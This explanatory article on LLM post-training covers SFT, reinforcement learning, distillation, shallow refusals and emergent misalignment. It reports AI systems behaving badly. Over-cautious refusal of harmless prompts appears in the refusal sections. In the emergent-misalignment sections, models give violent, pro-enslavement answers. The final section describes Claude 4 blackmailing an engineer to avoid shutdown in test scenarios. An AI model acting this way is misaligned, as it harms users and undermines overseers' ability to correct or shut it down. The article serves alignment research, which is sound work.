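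### What R1-Zero gained and lacked

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base and put each question into a short template. The template described a conversation in which an assistant reasons and then answers, with a pair of tags around each part. The model wrote 16 responses to each question. A program gave equally weighted rewards for a correct final answer and for using the tags. The team chose not to show the model examples of reasoning, because human solutions often leave out the steps in which people check their work.

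On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the team sampled several answers and took the most common one. The responses also grew longer during training. The model increasingly checked its results and tried other approaches, often after writing "wait".

However, R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of reasoning. DeepSeek thinks this happened because the base model's training data was mostly in those two languages. Training rewarded correct answers whether or not a person could follow the reasoning, so it did not discourage the mixing. R1-Zero was also weak at writing and general questions, which its training had not covered.

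### How DeepSeek trained R1

For R1, DeepSeek used four stages:

1. SFT on a few thousand examples of reasoning in a readable, conversational style.
2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with an extra reward equal to the share of words in the intended language.
3. A second round of SFT. DeepSeek sampled responses from the model, kept the good ones and added other material, such as writing tasks. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), gives the total as about 800,000 examples.
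4. Reinforcement learning on a mix of tasks. Programs checked the reasoning, and reward models scored helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model could learn to exploit them.

The table compares R1-Zero with R1 after each stage. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics competition.

| Test | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 (R1) |
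|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (explicit requirements) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (win rate) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |

After a few thousand demonstrations, the model followed instructions far better than R1-Zero. The largest rise on AlpacaEval came in the last stage, which suggests that the reward models did more than the demonstrations to bring the model's answers in line with what judges like.

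R1 never reached R1-Zero's scores on CNMO and GPQA. DeepSeek attributes the low reasoning scores after stage 1 to the small number of examples. It also found that the language reward slightly reduced performance, but it doesn't explain why a gap remained at the end. SFT may have steered the model away from some of the better strategies that R1-Zero found, but the two models differed in too many ways to be sure.

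### Why reinforcement learning needs a usable start

R1-Zero could learn from rewards because its base model already solved about one AIME problem in six. In GRPO, the method DeepSeek used, the responses to one question form a group, and response i with reward rᵢ gets the training weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a correct response gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. If one of 16 responses is correct, it gets a weight of +3.9 and each of the others gets −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every weight is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

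If each response has a probability p of being correct, the chance of at least one success among G responses is

1 − (1 − p)^G

The table applies this to DeepSeek's settings of 16 responses per question and 32 questions per training step, as if all questions were equally hard.

| Chance that a response is correct | At least one success in 16 | Questions with a success, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.05 |
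| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.5 |
| 1% | 15% | 5 |
| 15.6% | 93% | 30 |

If each response had a 0.1% chance of being correct, about 60% of training steps would contain no correct answer, since each step has 512 responses and 0.999^512 is about 0.6. The developer would need nearly 700 responses to a question for an even chance of at least one correct answer. Real datasets contain some easier questions, which the model can learn from first. R1-Zero could also earn the reward for using the tags before it answered any question correctly.

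SFT can raise p before reinforcement learning begins. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* with Llama 3.1 8B, a general model with little mathematics in its pre-training. They first tuned it on about 46,000 worked solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, and reinforcement learning then started at about 60% of the maximum reward. Methods that added demonstrations during reinforcement learning, without a separate SFT stage, started near zero. One of them, LUFFY, barely improved in 500 steps.

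### Do the demonstrations have to be correct?

If SFT only has to make success possible, the demonstrations may not need to contain good reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* tested this with OLMo 2 1B on school math problems from GSM8K. The researchers corrupted correct solutions with six kinds of mistake the model itself had made, such as multiplying instead of dividing. They then tuned the model on 361 versions of the data, from fully correct to fully corrupted.

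After SFT alone, accuracy fell from 43.6% with correct data to an average of 13.8% when every example was corrupted. After reinforcement learning, the average was about 60% at every level of corruption.

The researchers also tried SFT on short addition problems that showed little more than the layout of an answer. One of the wrong examples gave 26 as the sum of 655 and 115. The table shows accuracy after reinforcement learning. A question counts as solved if at least one of two answers was correct.

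| SFT before reinforcement learning | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 35.0% |
| Full set of correct GSM8K solutions | 60.7% |
| Eight correct additions | 60.9% |
| Eight wrong additions | 69.3% |

The wrong additions are probably not better training data than the correct ones, so the gap between the last two rows may be due to chance. But larger sets of additions, right or wrong, also beat the full solutions. The researchers suggest that longer training on detailed solutions makes the model explore less during reinforcement learning. They conclude that SFT mainly needs to teach the form of an answer.

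The scoring probably exaggerates the benefit of SFT, because it accepted only answers in an exact format and the model without SFT formatted its work poorly. With 32 attempts at each question, that model solved 80.1% of them, and SFT added less than 10 points. The study also covers only one small model and one simple type of problem. A general assistant has many more forms to learn, such as conversations and calls to software tools.

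### Gains that came from software bugs

Other researchers have mixed SFT and reinforcement learning in a single stage, and several reported better results than with the usual order of SFT followed by reinforcement learning. According to Yu and colleagues, Limozin and colleagues found that some of these gains came from bugs in the software used for the comparison.

Training software often saves memory by splitting a batch of examples into smaller parts and adding up their gradients before updating the weights. Under one memory-saving setting, a bug in the widely used program DeepSpeed meant that only the gradients from the first part were used. A second bug, in OpenRLHF, averaged the loss within each part, then across parts, so a part with few response tokens counted as much as one with many. Fixing both bugs raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B after SFT from 48.3 to 54.0. The DeepSpeed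 bug caused most of the difference, and it didn't affect the mixed methods because they ran on other software.

With working software, SFT followed by reinforcement learning averaged 57.0 on six mathematics tests, against 53.2 for the best mixed method, SRFT. For Llama, the averages were 43.7 and 21.5. SRFT still led on three tests of science and general knowledge (62.5 against 59.9). Limozin and colleagues reran only two of the mixed methods and took the other scores from the original papers.

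This supports keeping the two stages separate, but the experiments don't include reinforcement learning without any demonstrations. Yu and colleagues conclude in their survey that SFT helps only under some conditions. Some studies of models that read images found that SFT made later reinforcement learning worse, especially when the base model was strong. Other studies found that a model from early in SFT was a better starting point than one trained for longer.

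### Specialists that teach a single model

The main recipes of 2026 keep SFT but change what follows it. Training one model on many subjects at once can improve one skill while harming another. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a way around this:

1. Xiaomi tunes the base model on millions of examples of conversation, reasoning, programming and tool use.
2. It trains separate specialists with reinforcement learning, for instance in programming, web search, mathematics and safety.
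3. A single student model learns from all the specialists through on-policy distillation.

In the last step, the student writes a response and the specialist for that subject calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. The token yₜ then receives the weight

Aₜ = log [p_teacher(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / p_student(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)]

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the weight is log 3, or about +1.1, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the weight is about −1.4. Every token gets its own signal, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning often gives one reward for a whole response. The student also gets corrections on text it wrote, which SFT on the teachers' responses would not provide. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model with twelve specialist teachers, compares this to the interactive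 form of imitation learning behind DAgger.

After distillation, MiMo-V2-Flash matched or beat its best teacher on 8 of 12 tests. Its score on AIME 2025 rose from 89.3% to 94.1%, just above the teacher's 93.9%. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, its score rose only from 42.5 to 45.4, below the teacher's 51.7. On creative writing, where no teacher had scored higher than the student's original 90.1, its score fell to 86.2.

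According to Lambert, DeepSeek and NVIDIA later adopted the method, and the latest GPT models use it too. The developers' reports show that the stages vary:

- In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), each specialist went through its own fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. Distillation from more than ten of them replaced the stage in which DeepSeek had previously trained one model on all tasks together.
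- For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA first took the student through general SFT and reinforcement learning, then through two rounds of distillation. The software engineering teacher had its own SFT, starting from the base model.
- *Open-MOPD* (2026) used three specialists, in mathematics, programming and instruction following, that all started from the same SFT model.

A shared starting point may make distillation easier. *MOPD* (2026) compared using teachers of the same origin as the student with using a larger outside model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, as the mathematics teacher. The outside teacher was stronger, but training with it became unstable, and one version collapsed after about 18 steps. A single SFT model is one way to give all the specialists a common origin, though DeepSeek's separate fine-tuning suggests it isn't the only way.

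Distillation has limits even with suitable teachers. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA reports that some scores peaked within a few steps and then declined. The company used distillation for Super but not for Lightning.

These developers also use SFT to teach much more than the form of an answer. Nemotron 3 Ultra's SFT data included about 3.7 million mathematics examples written by DeepSeek's models and 3.5 million programming examples written by an OpenAI model. The study of corrupted solutions suggests that much of the detail in such examples may be unnecessary before reinforcement learning, but nobody has tested that at this scale.

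### Instruction data before post-training

Earlier stages of training now cover some of what SFT used to teach. Qwen2.5's pre-training data included question–answer pairs, and Olmo 3's mid-training data contained billions of tokens from instruction datasets. DeepSeek-V4's mid-training included agentic data, which covers tasks a model carries out in several steps.

This works because pre-training and SFT use the same loss. In pre-training, though, the model usually learns to predict the question as well as the answer, and the examples make up only a small part of the text.

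A base model can also learn from such examples by accident. DeepSeek says it trained DeepSeek-V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The data also included a lot of mathematics and code, with worked reasoning. So although R1-Zero skipped the SFT stage, its base model had probably seen many demonstrations. Even so, DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often of the six base models that Liu and colleagues tested.

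### Putting preferences into pre-training

Developers can move preferences, as well as instructions, into pre-training. Korbak, Shi and colleagues tried this with small models of 124 million weights in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). In their most successful method, conditional training, a program scores every sentence or line of the training text and puts a marker for "good" or "bad" in front of it. The model learns to predict the text along with the markers. To generate text, the user starts with the "good" marker.

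The model can therefore learn facts and grammar from unpleasant text without imitating it by default. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 in samples from a model with ordinary pre-training and 0.0011 in samples from one with conditional training. Conditional training also reduced leaks of personal information and violations of a Python style guide. Adding the markers only in later fine-tuning, on up to 1.6 billion tokens, reduced toxicity much less. Korbak and colleagues argue that it is better for a model to avoid learning a behaviour than to learn it and then try to unlearn it.

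But the models were tiny, and automatic scorers stood in for human preferences. A rule against insults is also much simpler than the preferences SFT conveys, and a model that avoids insults may still continue a request instead of answering it.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested a related idea with models of 6.9 billion weights. They added invented documents about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations, and these made up about 1% of the training text. They asked the models to choose between a good and a bad action in situations such as an impending shutdown. The share of bad choices fell from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on questions for which they had written no documents. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit.

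The difference persisted after both models went through the same SFT and DPO. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on the extra documents made the bad choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The test used two-option questions, so the results may not predict what a model does in a real task. Tice and colleagues present the method as an addition to post-training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), which studies training on similar documents, also follows it with fine-tuning that teaches the model its task.

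### What SFT is still needed for

A developer can skip SFT if the base model sometimes succeeds and a program can check its answers. For a general assistant, SFT is still the simplest way to teach things that a reward for correct answers doesn't measure, such as using the user's language, laying out the reasoning clearly and calling tools in the right format. It is also the usual remedy when a model succeeds too rarely for reinforcement learning to work.

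SFT matters less for getting a model to answer at all than it did for GPT-3, because many base models have already been trained on questions with answers. Reinforcement learning now contributes more to improving reasoning, and comparisons and reward models contribute more to teaching preferences. Xiaomi, DeepSeek and NVIDIA still kept a fine-tuning stage in their 2026 recipes, and NVIDIA's used millions of examples.

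## Does following instructions make a model safe?

A model that does whatever users ask will also help users who want to cause harm. The contractors who trained InstructGPT put helpfulness first even when a request was harmful. Ouyang and colleagues explain that training the model to refuse would have required difficult decisions about when it should refuse, which they left to later work.

In toxicity tests by Ouyang and colleagues, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful text. Without that request, the two models were about equally toxic. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. Training had made the model better at following both kinds of instructions. Ouyang and colleagues write that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models is that, in most cases, they do what the user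 says even if it could lead to real harm.

A general rule against harmful text would not have been easy to write either. Someone might want toxic sentences to train a toxicity filter, and the model can't detect how people will use its output.

### How many examples does it take to teach refusals?

A small number of demonstrations can teach a model to refuse many harmful requests. Of LIMA's 1,000 training examples, 13 had a toxic or malicious prompt, and Zhou and colleagues wrote responses that rejected all or part of the request and explained why. When tested on 30 sensitive prompts, LIMA responded safely to 80% of them. It declined to give a celebrity's address, for instance. But it responded safely to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worse when the prompt merely implied that intent. The test is too small to give a reliable rate of safe responses.

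In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tuned LLaMA with 7 billion weights on 20,000 of Alpaca's instructions. They added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, which were harmful instructions paired with safe responses from GPT-3.5, mostly refusals. Without the safety examples, 44 of the first 50 responses to malicious instructions were unsafe. Adding 100 examples reduced harmfulness, as scored by another model, and adding 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. The tuned model's win rate against text-davinci-003 on ordinary requests stayed between 30% and 34%, so the added refusals did not make it noticeably less helpful.

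Too many safety examples caused a different problem by making the model overly cautious. Bianchi and colleagues tested the model with 50 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as questions about killing weeds or where to shoot a photo. After training on 2,000 safety examples, the model responded to more than half of these prompts with exaggerated caution. The researchers suspect that the training data had too few harmless requests of this type. The model had apparently learned to react partly to words like "kill" instead of to whether the request was harmful.

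The form of the examples also affected safety. Models trained on harmful questions, such as how to break into a house, complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the same requests phrased as instructions to write a guide. A model's stated opinions didn't reliably predict its behaviour either. Even when trained without safety examples, LLaMA usually gave a safe answer when asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but it would write an argument for the claim when told to.

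### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Lin and colleagues found that tuning changes a model's predictions most at the start of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern for safety in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They ran base and chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma on the same harmful answers and compared their predictions at each token. The KL divergence between the base and chat versions was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones.

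The opening words of a response largely determine the rest. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Forcing the base version of Llama 2 to start with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced its share of harmful responses from 68.6% to 2.1%, because it had learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal. Safety training can therefore succeed on standard tests by making such openings likely, while changing little else.

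The probability of a harmful response h to a prompt x has two factors:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) · P(rest of h | x, h₁)

Suppose training lowers the probability of the first token, h₁, from 50% to 0.1% but leaves the probability of the rest of the response, given h₁, at 80%. The probability of the whole response falls from 40% to 0.08%. But if a response does begin with h₁, the rest is as likely as before.

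Neither SFT nor RLHF normally corrects this. People who write demonstrations have no reason to write a refusal that starts halfway through a harmful answer. In RLHF, a model that refuses at the outset hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so training almost never penalizes what it would write after one.

To address this, Qi and colleagues trained the model on such unnatural examples. They took 256 harmful instructions and, half the time, put up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal, computing the loss only on the refusal. They also included ordinary Alpaca requests with the original model's own answers, to preserve its usual behaviour. In tests where a harmful answer was already under way, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave a harmful response 42% to 57% of the time before this training and 3% to 5% afterwards. Its win rate on AlpacaEval fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

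Preference training can also affect later parts of a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that trains in stages. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between the 20th and 100th tokens.

"Shallow" describes a model's outputs better than its internal activations. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that aligned models' activations still distinguish harmful from harmless content deep into a response. The signal is clearest when researchers insert the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn. The activations therefore contain the information needed to stop, even when the model keeps writing.

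### Why later training can weaken refusals

Further fine-tuning can make a model refuse harmful requests less often, even when the new data is harmless. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, some harmless datasets weakened Llama 2's refusals considerably, while Gemma's hardly changed. When the researchers limited how far fine-tuning could change the first five tokens of a response, the models kept most of their refusals and still learned the new tasks about as well.

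Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a mathematical account of why earlier training wears off. Let p₊ be the probability that a response will turn out safe and p₋ the probability that it will not. For each possible next token i, let aᵢ be its probability among safe responses and bᵢ its probability among unsafe ones. In the simplest case, the model's existing predictions contribute this term to the change in safety during SFT:

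−p₊ Σᵢ aᵢ² + p₋ Σᵢ bᵢ²

If p₊ is high, the first part dominates, and it works against safety. Its size depends on how narrow the safe responses are. Σ aᵢ² is 1 if every refusal starts with the same token and 0.1 if refusals start with one of ten equally likely tokens. The new training data adds a separate term, which can be larger than this one and can work for or against safety.

The theory predicts that safety training lasts longer when its data is more varied. To test this, Huang and colleagues tuned models on four safety datasets, ranging from one that used a single fixed refusal to one with responses in many styles. They then trained the models on Alpaca's ordinary instructions. The models were similarly safe before this second step, but those tuned on less varied safety data lost their safety faster. The researchers could not measure the formula's terms in models of this size, so the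 experiment supports the direction of the prediction but not the formula itself.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also make a model behave badly in areas its training data didn't cover. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) call this emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with a response that contained a security flaw and no comment or warning. After training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests.

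They then asked it eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o scored the answers for harm, and the researchers excluded incoherent ones. The tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. In some answers, the tuned model said that AI should enslave humans, and in others it gave violent advice or praised Nazi ideology. With the more capable GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. Because the researchers chose the questions, these rates don't show how often an ordinary user would see such answers.

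Three control experiments helped narrow down the cause:

- Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, so training on programming was not to blame.
- Models trained on the same insecure code did not either, if the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching.
- Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply, but showed no similar change elsewhere.

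The second control is the most informative because it used identical code. Betley and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the intention the examples imply, since providing flawed code is helpful when the user asked for it but malicious when the user didn't. The third control shows that emergent misalignment differs from a loss of refusals. Models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a test of refusals alone could have missed the problem.

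Training on data other than code can also produce the effect. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on number sequences from a model that they had instructed to be evil, leaving the instruction out of the training data. The tuned model gave misaligned answers, mostly when the questions were formatted like the training data. The sequences often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. But *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that sequences from a misaligned model can pass on misalignment even after researchers remove such numbers. A developer who reads the examples may therefore find nothing wrong with them.

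Betley and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, after training it on insecure code, so safety training isn't the cause either. The model answered every question with code, so they put the questions inside a programming task. That made it harder to tell misaligned answers from ordinary insecure code, but the difference from a base model trained on secure code was large.

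These datasets are much narrower than those for general instruction tuning. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites Minder and colleagues, who argue that purely narrow data is an unrealistic stand-in for full training and that researchers should mix in harmless examples. Betley and colleagues cite an experiment in which the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure. A few bad demonstrations in a large, varied dataset are therefore less likely to produce this effect.

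### Does tuning select a character?

One explanation is that the base model has learned to write in the voices of many different characters, and tuning makes some of them more likely. Pre-training text includes helpful experts, careless programmers and villains. Training on a response that fits a villain better than an expert would then make villainous answers more likely everywhere.

Bayes' rule gives a simplified picture of this. For a character c and training examples with prompts xᵢ and responses yᵢ,

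P(c | examples) ∝ P(c) · Πᵢ P(yᵢ | xᵢ, c)

Suppose the odds that an assistant is malicious rather than well-meaning start at 1 to 999. A malicious assistant gives flawed code without a warning half the time, and a well-meaning one does so by mistake 1% of the time. Each insecure example multiplies the odds by 50, so after three examples they are about 125 to 1 that the assistant is malicious. If the user asks for flawed code to use in a class, both assistants would supply it, so the odds stay at 1 to 999 however many examples there are. SFT doesn't literally carry out this calculation, but the calculation fits the results of Betley and colleagues' controls.

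Some direct evidence also comes from inside the networks. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, trained on GPT-4o's base model, to find features that could make the model misaligned. The feature with the strongest effect was most active on pre-training text quoting morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature.

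*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four models with public weights. Training on misaligned data strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. Artificially strengthening single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Reversing the change brought misaligned models almost back to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

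These interventions are good evidence that the features help cause the behaviour, but a single villain is probably too simple an explanation. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of behaviour in each. The misalignment rate on Betley and colleagues' questions tracked the total amount of change well, but left about 40% of the variation between behaviour profiles unexplained. In one case, a dataset that produced no misaligned answers to those questions still increased deception. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations before narrow fine-tuning could partly predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. This fits the view that pre-training shapes the outcome, but the evidence is tentative.

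According to the summary in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Soligo and colleagues found that the model becomes malicious in general, not just about code, because a broad change of character is easier to learn. In the calculation above, a character who is malicious only about code would start with even lower odds than one who is malicious in general. Both would explain the examples equally well, so the generally malicious character would remain more likely.

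### What demonstrations leave open

SFT is limited as a way to make a model safe because its loss depends only on what the model does with the training prompts. Two models that give the same probabilities to every response on those prompts have the same loss, however differently they behave on other prompts.

Suppose all the safety demonstrations show an assistant refusing harmful requests in a chat. At least three dispositions would reproduce them:

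- refusing whenever the request would harm someone;
- refusing whenever the request contains certain words;
- refusing harmful requests in a chat, but not when working with software tools.

The exaggerated caution that Bianchi and colleagues measured resembles the second of these. More demonstrations can rule out particular alternatives, for instance by including harmless requests with the word "kill", but no dataset covers every situation. The model's behavior in situations the dataset doesn't cover depends on its pre-training and on which solution training happens to find.

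Testing has the same limit, because a test also covers only some situations. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The rate of misaligned answers to the standard questions fell to 0.1%, but the model still occasionally gave misaligned answers when prompts resembled the original programming data. A developer who saw only the standard results would have concluded that the second round of training had fixed the problem.

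Huang and colleagues found another trace of earlier training. Retraining a misaligned model on harmless data returned its scores to about where they started, but the model then became misaligned again faster than it had the first time. Longer training on the misaligned data made this relapse faster.

### How well does good behaviour generalise?

Tuned behaviour can still extend beyond the training data. FLAN and T0 followed instructions for kinds of tasks they had not been trained on. More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English, yet Ouyang and colleagues found that the model could follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code. They judged these abilities from examples instead of measuring them, and the model sometimes replied in English to a prompt in another language.

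Zhou and colleagues analysed 20 of LIMA's responses to prompts unlike any of its training examples. They rated 45% as excellent and 20% as failures. In their main sample, where most prompts resembled the training data, 50% were excellent and 12% failed. With so few prompts, there is no clear difference between the two samples.

Safe behaviour can generalise as well. LIMA responded safely to most of the 30 sensitive prompts after training on 13 sensitive examples, and training on Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples reduced harmful responses on several test sets from different sources. Even emergent misalignment is evidence that a model can learn a general trait from a few examples and show it in new situations. If so, good demonstrations should be able to teach good traits in the same way.

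Developers lack a reliable way to predict how far a behaviour will spread. InstructGPT's instruction-following extended to code, for example, but the model sometimes accepted a false premise in a question. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues think the training data contained too few questions with false premises.

### Training on reasons

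If demonstrations don't make the intended principle clear, a developer could try to teach it directly. Model spec midtraining, which Anthropic proposed in 2026, adds a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning. The developer first trains the model on synthetic documents that explain the intended behaviour and the reasons for it, then on demonstrations.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) compared several ways to teach a model reasons for how it should behave. They wanted to fix a fault in the Claude 4 models, which sometimes took harmful actions in fictional test scenarios where they worked by themselves with software tools, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They think this happened mainly because the safety data consisted mostly of chats without tools, so in unfamiliar situations the model acted the way pre-training text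 had led it to expect an AI in a dramatic story to act. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

They first tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses to scenarios much like the test, keeping only those in which the assistant behaved well. For a second dataset, they generated responses to similar scenarios with added instructions that encouraged the assistant to discuss its values, then removed the instructions before training. In a third dataset, the user rather than the assistant faced a dilemma, and the assistant gave advice. The table shows the average rate of misaligned behaviour on three tests.

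| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Good behaviour with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| Good behaviour with ethical reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Plain demonstrations helped surprisingly little, given how closely they resembled the test. The advice data was much less like the test, but it did as well as the largest set of scenarios while using less than a twentieth as many tokens. The model trained on the advice data also did best on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour, which makes it less likely that the model had only learned to pass one type of test.

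The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of reasons, because the extra instructions may have improved the responses in other ways. For the advice data, the most important step was having Claude rewrite each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without this step, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19%. The first drafts were already advice, so the quality of the reasoning seems to matter more than whether a response includes any.

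Training on documents can also help. Before ordinary fine-tuning on chats, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on texts about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. In their best version, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The improvement from such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. Tice and colleagues also found that invented documents about well-behaved AI systems had a lasting effect on smaller models.

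De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested the idea with a simpler behaviour. They tuned Qwen3-4B on mathematics solutions with boxed final answers, then checked whether it also boxed its answers to other questions. In one version, each response began with a sentence stating that the assistant always boxes its final answer, and in another, it began with a neutral sentence about the question.

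| Training data | Boxed answers outside mathematics |
|---|---|
| Examples only | 10.3% |
| Examples with the neutral sentence | 62.5% |
| Examples with the stated rule | 94.5% |

The stated rule worked best, but a sentence that didn't mention boxes produced more than half as much gain. De la Fuente and Conmy can't explain this. Other neutral sentences worked less well, with rates as low as 21.5%. Part of the benefit of adding reasons may therefore come from something other than their content, and experiments that don't test a neutral sentence could overestimate the content's effect.

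Including reasons in training responses can also make bad traits, not just good ones, carry over more strongly to new situations. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to argue against being shut down. In new scenarios, it argued most strongly when its training responses had explained at length why its continued operation mattered.

Later fine-tuning can remove a trait that earlier fine-tuning instilled. De la Fuente and Conmy studied a version of Qwen3-32B trained on responses in which Claude applied a philosophy meant to reduce self-interested behaviour. The training lowered its score on graduate-level science questions. Adding ordinary requests, paired with Qwen's own answers, to the training data recovered most of the loss and kept the new behaviour. But further supervised fine-tuning on harmless data could erase the behaviour while leaving the science score intact. The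 behaviour survived better when the model had first been trained on documents about the philosophy, or when the original training had included Qwen's own answers.
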